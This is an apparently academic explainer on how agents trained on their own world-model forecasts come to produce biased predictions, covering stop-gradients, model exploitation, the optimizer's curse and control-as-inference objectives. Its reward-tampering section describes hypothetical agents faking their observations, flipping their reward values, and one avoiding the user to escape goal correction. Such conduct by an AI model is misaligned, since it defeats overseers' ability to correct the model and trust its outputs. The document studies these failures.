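# Training signals computed from an agent's own predictions and the pressure to distort them

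## Training on forecasts, and five ways a forecast can become biased

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to choose actions that earn a high numerical score. The score ordinarily depends on what happens after the agent acts. In some training schemes, a learned model instead predicts what an action or plan would lead to, and the training code scores that forecast. This saves a lot of real-world trial and error, but an agent can then score well either by finding a plan with good consequences or by pairing a mediocre plan with an overly favorable forecast. A flattering prediction is a forecast that makes a plan score better than its true consequences warrant. The question is which schemes encourage flattering predictions, by what mechanism, and how strongly.

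### Policies, returns and world models

The part of an agent that chooses actions is its policy. In the standard picture, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, lays out at book length, the policy picks an action, the environment sends back an observation, and a reward function turns the step into a number. The return is the total reward of one course of events, usually with later rewards discounted:

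G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17, so a quicker agent scores slightly better. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

A world model is the part of an agent, or a separate network, that predicts what will follow from an action. In the narrow sense, defined in the survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), it is a pair of learned functions. One assigns probabilities to the next state given the current state and action, and the other predicts the reward. In the broad sense, it is any general-purpose simulator that can answer what-if questions. The narrow kind is enough to compute a predicted return. From a starting state, the policy chooses an action and the model predicts the next state and reward.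 These steps repeat from each new state, and the predicted return is the sum of the rewards.

*Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) uses J(p, π) for the expected return of a policy π when the world behaves as model p predicts, and p* for the way the world really behaves. The forecast is too favorable to the policy whenever the predicted return, J(p, π), exceeds the true return, J(p*, π).

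Suppose an agent can choose between two plans. The safe plan always returns 3. The risky plan returns 10 with probability 0.1 and 1 otherwise, so its true mean is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. A world model with accurate probabilities therefore ranks the safe plan ahead by 1.1. If the model instead assigns probability q to the large payoff, the risky plan's predicted return is 1 + 9q, which exceeds the safe plan's return when q is above 2/9, or about 0.22. The agent will therefore choose the worse plan if the model overestimates a 10% chance as slightly more than 22%. Using the reward to train the world model itself pushes q upward, toward this error.

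### The training loop

Most agents with a world model are trained in a loop of three steps, which Mete and colleagues describe as the common framework of several leading systems. First, the agent acts in the real environment and stores its observations, actions and rewards. Next, the training code fits the world model to this record. Finally, the model generates imagined sequences of events, which the code uses to improve the policy. The loop then repeats with the improved policy.

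The second and third steps use different scores, which matters for bias. In the second step, the world model scores well if it assigned high probability to what happened. If the record holds a hundred tries of the risky plan and ten of them earned a reward of 10, the best-fitting q is 0.1, and a higher q fits worse. In the third step, the score is the predicted return. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how the Dreamer agents, a well-known series of game-playing and robot-control systems, compute it. They start from a recorded state, roll the model forward a fixed number of steps, sum the predicted rewards, and add an estimate of the rewards beyond that horizon from another network, the critic. The policy then shifts toward actions associated with high totals.

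Some systems train without acting in the environment at all. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, the newest Dreamer, which learned from a fixed set of recordings of people playing Minecraft. The developers trained the world model on the recordings, added a policy and a reward predictor fitted to the same data, and then improved the policy using only experience simulated by the world model. The agent was then able to obtain diamonds in the game, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) uses a similar method for the Atari game Boxing. Other systems use the model when choosing each action. The agent searches over possible futures from its current state, takes the first action of the best one, and searches again.

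Training on forecasts is appealing because experience can be slow or unsafe to gather. Murphy notes that leading methods without a world model need millions of frames, or many days of play, to learn to play Atari games well, while people need minutes. OpenAI's robot hand needed 100 years of simulated experience to learn to manipulate a Rubik's cube. Hafner and colleagues add that running a half-trained robot in the physical world is often unsafe. Software agents face a milder version of the problem. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text-based world models, mentions agents that design machine-learning systems, which can need hours of computing to test a single candidate.

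### What gets scored

Developers can score other kinds of forecasts besides imagined trajectories of predicted states and rewards. Agents built on language models often forecast in words. WebDreamer, one of the systems Li and colleagues survey, uses a language model to describe the page each possible click would open, scores the descriptions, and then clicks. Dyna-Think, another system in the survey, trains the agent to write such forecasts in its reasoning and choose the action whose imagined result best advances the task.

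A stated plan, or finished work that nobody has run yet, can also be scored. One system in the survey writes imaginary test reports for candidate software patches and picks the one with the best report before running the more resource-intensive real tests. An overseer who approves or rejects a plan based on its expected consequences does much the same thing by judgement.

Other schemes score the accuracy of a prediction. These look safest, since the score depends on the real outcome and a rosy forecast of a bad outcome loses points. RLVR-World rewards a language model when its predicted next state matches the recorded one, measured by exact match in text games and by word overlap for web pages. Such literal tests mark down correct paraphrases, so some developers use a second language model to judge whether a prediction is right. Li and colleagues note that this encourages the predictor to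 exploit the judge.

The most extreme case is a score that comes from the model's own confidence. In RAP, a single language model proposes reasoning steps, predicts where they lead, and supplies the rewards that guide a search among them. Those rewards combine the probability the model gives to an action, its confidence in the predicted state, and its evaluation of its own work, without using any outside outcome. Searching this way can still work well. On a block-stacking puzzle, a 33-billion-parameter model using RAP beat GPT-4, which reasoned step by step without search. But this kind of score can't correct a model that is confidently wrong.

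### Where the score stops

Neural networks learn by gradients, which measure how the score would change if each of the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers) moved slightly. The training software computes gradients by tracing the score back through all the calculations that produced it, then nudges each parameter in the direction that improves the score. In an imagined rollout, the world model does many of those calculations, so unless the code prevents it, training can also adjust the world model to forecast higher returns.

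A stop-gradient is the usual way to prevent it. The documentation of JAX, a widely used numerical library, defines a stop-gradient as an operation that returns its input unchanged but blocks the gradient. Its example is the function x² at x = 3, where the slope is 6. With a stop-gradient around x, the result is still 9, but the software computes a slope of 0 because it treats the 3 as a fixed number.

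In the third step of the training loop, the stop-gradient goes between the predicted return and whatever would otherwise learn from it. Murphy's version of the Dreamer equations applies it to the imagined return when training both the critic and the policy. The policy can still learn which actions went with high imagined returns, but it cannot raise those returns by changing the forecasts behind them. In the two-plan example, a policy trained with a stop-gradient can switch from the risky plan to the safe one, but it cannot change q.

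Dreamer 4 gets the same separation by freezing its main network during imagination training and updating only the small policy and value components. Hafner and colleagues report that training the whole network brings small further gains but takes more computation, and that the losses for accurate prediction must then stay switched on to preserve what the network has learned. They also built the network so that its predictions of the future cannot draw directly on information about the current task. If the task is to collect diamonds, for example, the network has little means of biasing its forecasts toward diamonds.

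Two practices are compatible with this separation, though they can look like breaches of it. First, a gradient may pass through a world model without changing it. *Accelerating Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State-Space World Models* (2025) uses the model as a differentiable simulator, so that the policy learns from how a small change in an action would change the predicted reward. A stop-gradient on the model's output would break that method, so the developer has to hold the model's parameters constant and let the gradient reach the policy. Second, reward data may shape a world model as long as the model's task is to predict recorded rewards correctly. Under that kind of training, predicting a reward of 10 when the record shows 1 is an error. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), on the third version of Dreamer, blocked either the gradients from predicting rewards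 and values or those from reconstructing observations, and found that the agent relied mostly on the reconstruction gradients.

Language models make the boundary harder to draw. Murphy observes that when developers train them by reinforcement learning, the policy and the world model are the same network. A developer can leave the words of a forecast out of the update, but rewarding the actions still changes the parameters that produce the forecast.

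### Five routes to a biased forecast

Direct training uses the score to adjust the predictor's parameters, so the predictor learns to make forecasts that score well. Similarly, a sales analyst whose bonus depends on the size of the forecast, regardless of actual sales, will soon forecast too high. Mete and colleagues deliberately introduce a small amount of this bias into a world model, because a slightly optimistic model leads the agent to try things it would otherwise neglect. When the bias is unwanted, a correctly placed stop-gradient removes it.

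Plan selection can bias a forecast without changing the model, because search or policy training picks the plans whose value the model happens to overestimate. A homeowner who collects ten honest quotes for a new roof and takes the cheapest has probably hired the builder who most underestimated the job. Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) warned that a policy can do well in the learned model and fail in reality, usually because it visits situations that the training data did not cover. This is usually called model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines it more strictly, calling a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that does better in the real environment. A model with q above 2/9 is exploitable in this sense. Real trials of the chosen plan help by exposing the overestimate, but a stop-gradient does not help because the errors existed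 before the search began.

Those trials happen only if the agent makes them, so data selection can also bias a forecast. The agent's actions decide which observations the model learns from, and so which of its errors get corrected. Someone who has one bad meal at a good restaurant and never goes back will keep underrating it, whereas someone who overrates a restaurant will probably return and find out. The resulting bias therefore tends to be downward. Mete and colleagues trace it to a control theory result from the 1970s, which showed that a model that learns only from its own policy's behaviour can end up right about the actions that policy takes and wrong about the rest. Its forecast for the policy in use is then accurate, but the highest return it predicts for any policy can be lower than the highest return achievable. Correcting this requires the agent to try the neglected actions, because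 more data from the same policy will not help.

With outcome influence, the forecast changes the event it forecasts. A public prediction that a sound bank will fail can cause a run that makes it fail, while a prediction of heavy traffic can send drivers elsewhere and turn out false. Any error can therefore be in either direction. In the bank's case, there may be no error to find afterwards, because the forecaster chose between two forecasts that would each have proved correct. Freezing the model does not prevent outcome influence, because people still hear the forecast and react to it. Changing who sees the forecast or how it is scored can help.

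Judge influence occurs when training or strategy shapes a forecast or plan to please whoever scores it. For example, a consultant might tell an eager board that a merger will pay for itself in two years, and tell a nervous regulator that job losses could be severe. The bias depends on the judge's preferences, so a cautious judge gets gloomy forecasts. More data about the world does little to correct this bias if the judge never compares the forecast with what happened.

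One system can have several of these biases at once. A stop-gradient protects a Dreamer-style agent from direct training, but plan selection still raises its forecasts for the plans it favours, and data selection can keep them low for plans it has abandoned. An overestimated return is therefore not evidence that reward has leaked into the world model. Even if the forecast return is accurate, the model may still be wrong about plans the agent never tries.

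## What happens when reward trains the world model: the theory

There is a good argument that scoring an agent on its predictions is safer than scoring it on its observations. It grew out of a thought experiment about agents that tamper with their own senses, in Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). The agent in it has a delusion box, a device that sits between the agent and its environment and runs whatever program the agent gives it. The box can replace any observation before the agent receives it.

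The agents in the thought experiment are idealised learners with unlimited computing power, so their behaviour depends mainly on what they value. A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observation, and it can program the box to report the maximum reward of 1 forever. Its choice depends on P, the probability it gives to there being a box, and r̄, the average reward it expects without one. Using the box is worth at least P, and ignoring it is worth at most 1 − P(1 − r̄), so the agent will use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). If the agent expects half the maximum reward without a box, this threshold is two-thirds.

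An agent whose goal is to see a particular thing also uses the box, because faking the sight is quicker than bringing it about. An agent rewarded for correctly predicting its next observation uses it too, because the box can supply a constant signal, which is easy to predict. Of the four kinds of agent Ring and Orseau considered, only the one that tries to learn as much as possible about its environment has reason to leave the box alone. Rewarding actions for the accuracy of predictions therefore differs from fitting a model to a record of what happened, because an agent that chooses actions can change what goes into the record.

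### Scoring the predicted world

The proposed remedy is to base the score on something the box cannot alter. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) describes an agent that evaluates whole interaction histories, meaning everything it has observed and done. The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* explains that this agent picks the action with the highest expected utility across possible future histories. It weights each history by how likely the action is to produce it, and by which utility functions would seem plausible by then. A history includes the agent's own actions, so a utility function can give a lower score to a future in which the agent programs the box and then sees many diamonds. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) instead describes an agent that computes utility from a model of the environment, which it learns from its observations and actions.

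*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot in a small grid that earns reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area. The robot can also stick pictures of diamonds on its own camera lens. If the reward function takes the camera image as input, the robot's best plan is to fill the view with fake diamonds and go to the goal area.

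Suppose the reward is instead computed from the robot's belief about where the diamonds are. The camera worked before the first picture went on, and the robot can clear the lens later, so keeping track of the real diamonds helps the model predict future observations. The model predicts that the sticker plan will end with pictures on the lens and no diamond in the goal area, so that plan scores badly, while pushing the real diamond into place scores well.

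Preventing an agent from tampering with the reward function itself requires a separate defence. Everitt and colleagues call it current reward function optimisation and trace it to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2007. The agent simulates the states a plan would lead to and scores them with the reward function it has now. It gains nothing by rewriting the function, because it doesn't use the rewritten version to score the plan.

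In a second version of the grid, the robot starts with a reward function that mistakenly values rocks over diamonds. Visiting the user corrects the function, and two special tiles let the robot flip the values itself. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent makes both values positive and collects both rocks and diamonds. An agent using current reward function optimisation has no reason to flip the values, but if it accounts for later changes to its goal, it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. If it instead plans as though its present reward function will guide all its later actions, it doesn't avoid the user or flip the values, and it gathers diamonds once the user has corrected the function.

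Both defences need an accurate forecast of what a plan would do. Hibbard acknowledged this on a web page, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, and added that an inaccurate model causes much simpler failures than self-deception. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may die using it.

The reward function also has to decode the model's beliefs correctly. Everitt and colleagues point out that one model might store 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). If further training switched a model from one encoding to the other, a fixed reward function would start to encourage the opposite behaviour, even if the model stayed just as accurate.

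Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent that plans with its current predictive model has no incentive to change that model through its actions. They assume that the reward function is fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. But a gradient update is not one of the agent's actions. If the training code adjusts the model to raise the score, the model changes regardless of what the agent would have chosen, and the changed model then scores the next plan. In the sticker example, training could raise the score by changing the forecasts until they show diamonds in the goal area no matter what the robot does.

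The safety argument therefore has a premise, which is that the world model learns only from how well it predicted what happened.

### Treating success as evidence

Developers have a good reason to give up that premise. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) notes that a more accurate model is not always more useful. A small error in a critical state can ruin a plan, while a large error about states the policy never visits does no harm. Researchers call this problem objective mismatch. A survey of proposed solutions, *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), includes methods that train the model and the policy together on one objective. These methods come from a framework called control as inference.

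Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, sets out the framework. Instead of asking which actions earn the most reward, it asks which actions the agent probably took, given that things went well. To make this precise, Levine adds a yes-or-no variable to each step, which is "yes" with probability exp(r) when the reward is r. Rewards have to be zero or below for this to be a probability, but subtracting the maximum reward from all of them arranges that. Success means "yes" at every step. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a trajectory τ, a complete sequence of states and actions, given success is

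p(τ | success) ∝ p(τ) · exp(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)

The term p(τ) covers the randomness of the world as well as the choice of actions, and the formula reweights both. If a friend drives across town and arrives on time, you can infer that she probably left early and that the traffic was probably light. She can choose to leave early next time, but she can't control the traffic.

The same thing happens in the calculation of values. Let V(s) be the log-probability of success from state s onward, and Q(s,a) the same quantity after taking action a in that state. Success requires a "yes" now and success from the next state s′, so exp Q(s,a) = exp r(s,a) · E[exp V(s′)]. Taking logs gives the rule for passing values backwards from later states to earlier ones, which researchers call a backup:

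Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + log E[exp V(s′)]

Standard reinforcement learning uses E[V(s′)] in place of the last term. The exponential lets one very good outcome dominate the average, even if it is unlikely and the alternatives are terrible. Levine warns that an agent using these values may take extreme risks for a small chance of a high reward.

An equivalent form of the last term shows the biased forecast inside it:

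log E_p[exp V] = max over q of { E_q[V] − KL(q‖p) }

Here p is the true distribution of next states and q is any alternative. KL(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(q/p) under q. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. The best q multiplies each true probability by exp V and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives exactly the distribution of next states given success. In Levine's interpretation, the agent assumes it can control the world's dynamics as well as its own actions, with a penalty that depends on how far the dynamics it chooses are from the true ones.

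In the earlier example, the safe plan always returns 3, and the risky plan returns 10 with probability 0.1 and 1 otherwise. The risky plan's value is log(0.1·e¹⁰ + 0.9·e¹) = 7.70, above both its true mean of 1.9 and the safe plan's 3. Conditioning on success raises the probability of the large return from 0.1 to 0.999, so the conditioned model forecasts a return of 9.99. Subtracting the KL penalty of 2.29 gives the value of 7.70. An agent that starts out indifferent between the plans and then conditions on success will choose the risky one 99% of the time.

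Levine corrects this by holding the dynamics fixed. The calculation considers only distributions in which states follow the true p and the policy π is free to change, and it looks for the closest match to the success-weighted distribution. The probabilities for the world's behaviour then appear on both sides and cancel, leaving an ordinary objective with a bonus for varied actions:

maximise E[ Σ ( r(s,a) − log π(a|s) ) ]

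The backup becomes Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V(s′)]. The risky plan is now worth 1.9 and the safe plan 3, so the agent picks the safe one 75% of the time. It picks the risky one the other 25% of the time because of the bonus for variety, since it no longer misjudges the odds. If all the rewards were ten times as large, it would pick the risky plan about once in 60,000 choices.

If each action has only one possible next state, the two backups agree because there are no alternative outcomes to reweight. But few learned models predict a single next state with certainty. Eysenbach and colleagues note that a neural network of limited capacity makes even a deterministic world look random, so reward can still reweight the predicted outcomes.

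### A biased model with a corrected score

Eysenbach and colleagues took the opposite approach to Levine's. They let reward bias the model and corrected the score instead. Let p(τ) be the probability of a trajectory when the policy acts in the real world, q(τ) its probability when the same policy acts in the model, and R(τ) its return, which must be positive. Then

log E_p[R] = log E_q[ (p/q) · R ] ≥ E_q[ log R + log(p/q) ]

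The equality holds because multiplying by p/q converts an average over imagined trajectories into an average over real ones. The inequality holds because the log of an average is never less than the average of the logs (Jensen's inequality). The left side is the log of the true expected return, and the right side is a score the agent can compute from imagined trajectories if it knows the ratio p/q. The policy's probabilities appear in both p and q and cancel, so the penalty log(p/q) depends only on how the modelled world differs from the real one.

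Because the inequality holds for every q, no world model can raise the penalised score above the true value, however optimistic its predictions. The training method splits the score over time, so with discount factor γ, each imagined step receives (1 − γ) log r + log(p/q), plus a constant.

Training then adjusts the policy and the model together to raise this score. The best model turns the inequality into an equality, which requires (p/q) · R to be the same for every trajectory. That gives

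q*(τ) = p(τ) · R(τ) / E_p[R]

So the model that scores best under this objective differs from the true one wherever returns vary. If one trajectory returns twice as much as another, q* doubles its relative probability. Eysenbach and colleagues prove the formula for a tighter variant of the objective, which also learns time-step weights. They add that the best model may need to remember more than the current state. This is because R covers the whole trajectory, including rewards the agent has already collected.

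For the risky plan, q* gives the large payoff a weight of 0.1 × 10 = 1 and the small payoff a weight of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The modelled chance of success is therefore 1/1.9, or 0.526, and the forecast return is 5.74. An agent that compares raw forecasts will choose the risky plan because 5.74 is higher than the other plan's 3, but it will earn only 1.9 on average.

The penalty reverses that choice. The model raised the probability of the large payoff from 0.1 to 0.526, so log(p/q) is log 0.19, or −1.66, and the outcome scores log 10 − 1.66 = 0.64. It lowered the probability of the small payoff from 0.9 to 0.474, so log(p/q) is +0.64, and that outcome scores log 1 + 0.64 = 0.64. Both scores equal log 1.9, the log of the plan's true mean. The safe plan has only one outcome, so it scores log 3, or 1.10, which is higher.

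An accurate model would also have led the agent to choose the safe plan, but it would have given the risky plan a lower score. With q at 0.1 there is no penalty, and the risky plan's average log return is 0.1 × log 10 = 0.23, well below the log of its average return, log 1.9 = 0.64. Averaging logs undervalues a gamble, and training can close the gap by making the model more optimistic. This optimism is harmless as long as the agent keeps subtracting the penalty from the plan's score.

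The size of the overestimate under raw reward follows from the formula for q*. The average of R under q* is E_p[R²]/E_p[R], which equals

true mean + (variance ÷ true mean)

The risky plan's return has a variance of 7.29, and 7.29/1.9 is 3.84, the gap between 1.9 and 5.74. The score of a plan with a certain outcome is not inflated, so raw scoring biases the choice toward risky plans.

The gap also depends on where the developer sets zero on the reward scale, so the strength of the distortion is partly arbitrary. Adding 100 to every return leaves the true ranking of the plans unchanged, but it lowers the modelled chance of the large payoff to 0.108. The model then forecasts 101.97 for the risky plan and 103 for the safe plan, so even raw scoring picks the correct plan.

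The agent does not know p, so Eysenbach and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish recorded transitions from imagined ones. If C is the classifier's probability that a transition is real, log(C/(1 − C)) estimates log(p/q). The world model is trained to produce transitions that lead to high value and that the classifier rates as real. The guarantee holds only if the classifier is perfect. A classifier that cannot distinguish the two kinds of transition outputs C = 0.5 for all of them, so the estimated penalty is zero. The risky plan then scores 0.526 × log 10 = 1.21, which is higher than the safe plan's 1.10.

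Eysenbach and colleagues departed from the theory more deliberately when they moved to larger control tasks. They kept the reward-biased training of the model but dropped the penalty from the policy's reward because it discouraged exploration. The theorem does not cover this version, in which the policy learns from raw rewards inside an optimistic model.

### An objective that favours variance

Chow, Ryu and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Model-based Policy Optimization*, also train the model and the policy on a single objective that includes log(p/q). Their method, VMBPO, uses the return itself where Eysenbach and colleagues use its log. Leaving out a similar penalty on changes to the policy, the objective is

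E_q[ η · R + log(p/q) ]

where η is a positive number that sets how much reward counts against the penalty. The best model multiplies the true probability of each next state by exp V and rescales, so it has the same optimistic dynamics that Levine derives by conditioning on success.

Chow and colleagues describe the objective as a lower bound, which is correct, but the quantity it bounds is log E_p[exp(η · R)]. Eysenbach and colleagues show that this quantity is itself at least η times the expected return. So once training has raised the objective as far as it will go, the score overestimates the expected return of any plan whose return varies. Dividing by η gives, for small η, approximately

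expected return + (η/2) · variance

The agent can therefore prefer a plan because its outcomes vary more. On this scale, the safe plan is worth 3, while the risky plan is worth 2.36 when η is 0.1, 3.04 when η is 0.2, and 7.70 when η is 1. The agent starts to prefer the risky plan when η is about 0.19. VMBPO penalizes its own optimism, but too little. To a first approximation, the biased model's forecast is too high by η times the variance, and the penalty offsets only half of that.

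The bias also affects a second policy. VMBPO alternates between fitting an optimistic model and policy and moving a baseline policy toward the optimistic one. The second step can run entirely on imagined data, which Chow and colleagues present as an advantage because it reduces the need for real-world trials. But the baseline policy then learns from a model that overstates the odds of good outcomes. Chow and colleagues contrast VMBPO with an earlier method, maximum a posteriori policy optimisation, which sets the dynamics in its calculation equal to those of the real system. This is the same restriction as Levine's, and it prevents reward from biasing the dynamics.

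If the training code raises the forecast return without any penalty, it pushes the modelled chance of the large payoff toward 1 and the forecast toward 10. The table compares the cases for the risky plan, with η = 1 for VMBPO.

| What trains the model | How the agent scores plans | Modelled chance of large payoff | Forecast return | Score, risky against safe | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes | Raw return | 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 against 3 | Safe |
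| Penalised log return | Penalised log return | 0.526 | 5.74 | 0.64 against 1.10 | Safe |
| Penalised log return | Raw return | 0.526 | 5.74 | 5.74 against 3 | Risky |
| VMBPO objective | VMBPO objective | 0.999 | 9.99 | 7.70 against 3 | Risky |
| Forecast return | Raw return | 1 | 10 | 10 against 3 | Risky |

In the second row, a forecast that is three times too high leads to the right choice. That is acceptable if the forecast is only an intermediate step in a calculation, but it is a problem if a person reads the 5.74 as a prediction or another program uses the model without the penalty.

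### Separation when policy and predictor share weights

Holding the dynamics fixed is easy in an equation and harder in a neural network that both chooses actions and predicts their results. Suppose the network imagines a trajectory and a fixed reward function gives it a predicted return R̂. If training adjusts every parameter that helped to produce the trajectory, the gradient of the average score is

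E[ R̂ · ( Σ ∇log π(a|s) + Σ ∇log q(s′|s,a) ) ]

The sum containing π makes high-scoring actions more likely, and the sum containing q makes high-scoring forecasts more likely. Levine's policy gradient contains only the sum for actions, because the dynamics are fixed.

Developers could easily include the sum for forecasts by accident when training a language model. Suppose the model writes a plan followed by a forecast of its results, and the score depends on the forecast. Training code that treats the whole text as one action will reward the words of the forecast along with those of the plan. This trains the forecast directly, even though no gradient passes through a simulator.

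It can act quickly. Let q, the modelled chance of the large payoff, be a logistic function of one adjustable number. An average update on the risky plan raises that number by 9q(1 − q) times the step size. With a step size of 1, two such updates raise q from 0.1 to 0.20 and then to 0.51. The agent switches to the worse plan when q reaches 0.22.

Leaving the forecast's words out of the update removes the sum for forecasts, but if the action and the forecast share weights, rewarding the action still changes the forecast. For a small update, the change in log q is proportional to the inner product of ∇log π and ∇log q, which measures how much the action and the forecast depend on the same weights in the same direction.

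The objective doesn't determine the sign of that product, so the side effect could make forecasts more pessimistic or more optimistic. The worrying case is a network in which learning to choose a plan also raises the predicted chance that the plan will succeed. The more optimistic forecast would raise the plan's score, and the higher score would reinforce the choice. Theory alone cannot settle whether this happens, because it depends on how a particular network represents plans and their consequences.

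One safeguard is for the developer to compute scores with a frozen copy of the predictor. This follows a pattern that Everitt and colleagues found in several of their solutions, which evaluate the future with the current version of whatever the agent might otherwise corrupt. The copy helps only until the developer replaces it. A replacement taken from the shared network carries over any drift that the policy updates caused, so the developer should first refit the network to recorded outcomes.

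Another option is to train for accuracy and reward together and rely on the accuracy term to limit distortion in the forecasts. If the score still trains the predictor, this works only when the weight on reward is small. Suppose training maximises the average log-probability of the recorded outcomes plus w times the forecast return. With w at 0.01, the q that maximises this sum for the risky plan is 0.109, close to the true 0.1. The agent starts to pick the wrong plan when w reaches about 0.08, and at 0.1 q is 0.28. If the score did not train the predictor, q would stay at 0.1 for any w.

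Active inference, a theory from neuroscience that treats perception and action as a single process of inference, seems at first to lack this kind of separation. *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) contrasts it with control as inference, which keeps an unbiased model of the world separate from the agent's goals, provided the agent assumes that it can affect the dynamics only through its actions. Active inference puts the goals into the model, which biases the model's predictions toward outcomes the agent prefers.

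The formula that scores a plan averages over the observations the agent expects, and the preferences determine how much each observation is worth, much as a reward function would. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) describes the standard version similarly, with preferences that are a fixed distribution over desired outcomes, which inference does not update, and a world model that learns by predicting observations. One formula can therefore contain both goals and forecasts without the goals training the forecasts.

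Kandemir and Çelikok also show that training for accuracy can fail if the model supplies its own targets. They consider an agent that groups raw states into categories and judges each grouping by how well it can predict the category labels. Coarse categories can be easy to predict even if they merge states that call for different actions. A forecaster who puts every day in the same category, for example, always predicts the category correctly. The data the agent gathers will never show that such a grouping is wrong, and in their analysis the agent's losses relative to the best policy can grow in proportion to the number of episodes. A developer who relies on accuracy training to protect a shared network from reward therefore needs to test the network's forecasts against something outside it, such as recorded observations.

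## Biased forecasts from a world model trained only for accuracy: the theory

A world model's forecasts can mislead the agent even if the model is trained only to predict what happens, and never to increase reward. Choosing the plan with the best forecast favours plans that the model overrates by mistake, and the chosen plan then determines what data the model gets next.

In the earlier two-plan example, the safe plan always returns 3, and the risky plan returns 10 with probability 0.1 and 1 otherwise. Suppose the record holds ten tries of the risky plan. The best-fitting probability of the large payoff is the share of tries that produced it. In 7% of such records, three or more tries produce the large payoff. The model's estimate of the probability is then 0.3 or higher and its predicted return is 3.7 or higher, so the agent picks the risky plan. If the agent instead has a hundred different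 plans with these same odds, and the record holds ten tries of each, the chance that at least one looks better than the safe plan is 99.9%. The agent therefore almost always picks a plan that is worse than the safe one, even though the estimate for each plan is right on average.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this problem. Suppose every plan is truly worth 2, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking of 10 plans will appear worth about 3.5 on average, and the best-looking of 100 about 4.5. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019) notes that the excess grows slowly, roughly as √(2 log K) for K options. It grows faster if the model occasionally makes wild errors, for example in situations its training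 data did not cover.

The curse is weaker when some plans are clearly better than others. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to the paper gives figures for three options. If the options are equally good, the average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations. It falls to 0.54 if the true values are one standard deviation apart and to 0.21 if they are two apart. Because of an error in the simulation, the original paper gave the last two figures as 0.22 and 0.05, which made the curse seem to fade faster than it does.

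*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician, points out that the agent's forecast can be wrong even when its decisions are not. If all the plans are worth 2, it loses nothing by picking any of them. The post also describes an analyst who picks the better-looking option in each of many situations and then averages over the situations. The errors don't cancel as they usually would in an average, because every situation contributes an error in the same direction. Planning with a world model has this structure, since the agent chooses an action, averages over what might happen, and chooses again. If it picks between two equally good actions at each of ten steps, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the forecast for the whole plan will be about 5.6 too high.

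Errors that all plans share don't cause this problem, because they can't make one plan look better than another. If 90% of the variance in the errors is common to all 100 plans, the best-looking plan appears to be worth 2.8, compared with 4.5 when the errors are unrelated. So a model that makes the same large error about every plan can be safer to plan with than one that makes smaller, unrelated errors.

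Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each forecast as evidence and combine it with a prior expectation, using Bayes' rule. Let m be the average value of plans of this kind, τ the standard deviation of their true values, and σ the standard deviation of the model's errors. If both distributions are normal, the revised estimate for a plan with forecast V is

m + (V − m) · τ²/(τ² + σ²)

This pulls every forecast toward m, more strongly when the model is less reliable. If all plans are worth exactly 2, τ is 0 and every forecast becomes 2. The table also covers a more realistic case, where true values vary around 2 with a standard deviation of 1, so the formula halves each forecast's distance from 2.

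| Plans compared | Best forecast, all plans worth 2 | Best forecast, true values vary | Average true value of the chosen plan | Best forecast after shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 2.85 | 3.20 | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| 10 | 3.54 | 4.18 | 3.09 | 3.09 |
| 100 | 4.51 | 5.55 | 3.77 | 3.77 |
| 1,000 | 5.24 | 6.58 | 4.29 | 4.29 |

Searching more plans does find better ones, but the forecast improves twice as fast as the plan. Shrinking closes the gap.

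Shrinking corrects the forecast without changing the choice when the model is equally reliable about every plan, but it can also change the choice when reliability varies between plans. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a forum post about the remedy, gave an example with boxes of coins. One box holds 50 coins and is labelled correctly. Nine others hold 45 coins each, but the commenter added random noise to their labels, which then ranged from 36 to 60. Someone who goes by the labels will take the box marked 60 and get 45 coins instead of 50.

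Another commenter objected that the revised estimates depend on a prior that is itself an estimate. This is a serious problem for world models because the formula requires σ, the typical size of the model's errors, and a developer knows least about σ where data is scarce, which is also where the largest errors tend to be. A simpler check is to re-evaluate the chosen plan with a second model whose errors did not affect the choice. If the two models' errors are independent, the second forecast is right on average. But two models trained on the same data will share its gaps, so they may overrate the same plan.

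### When a model ranks policies in the wrong order

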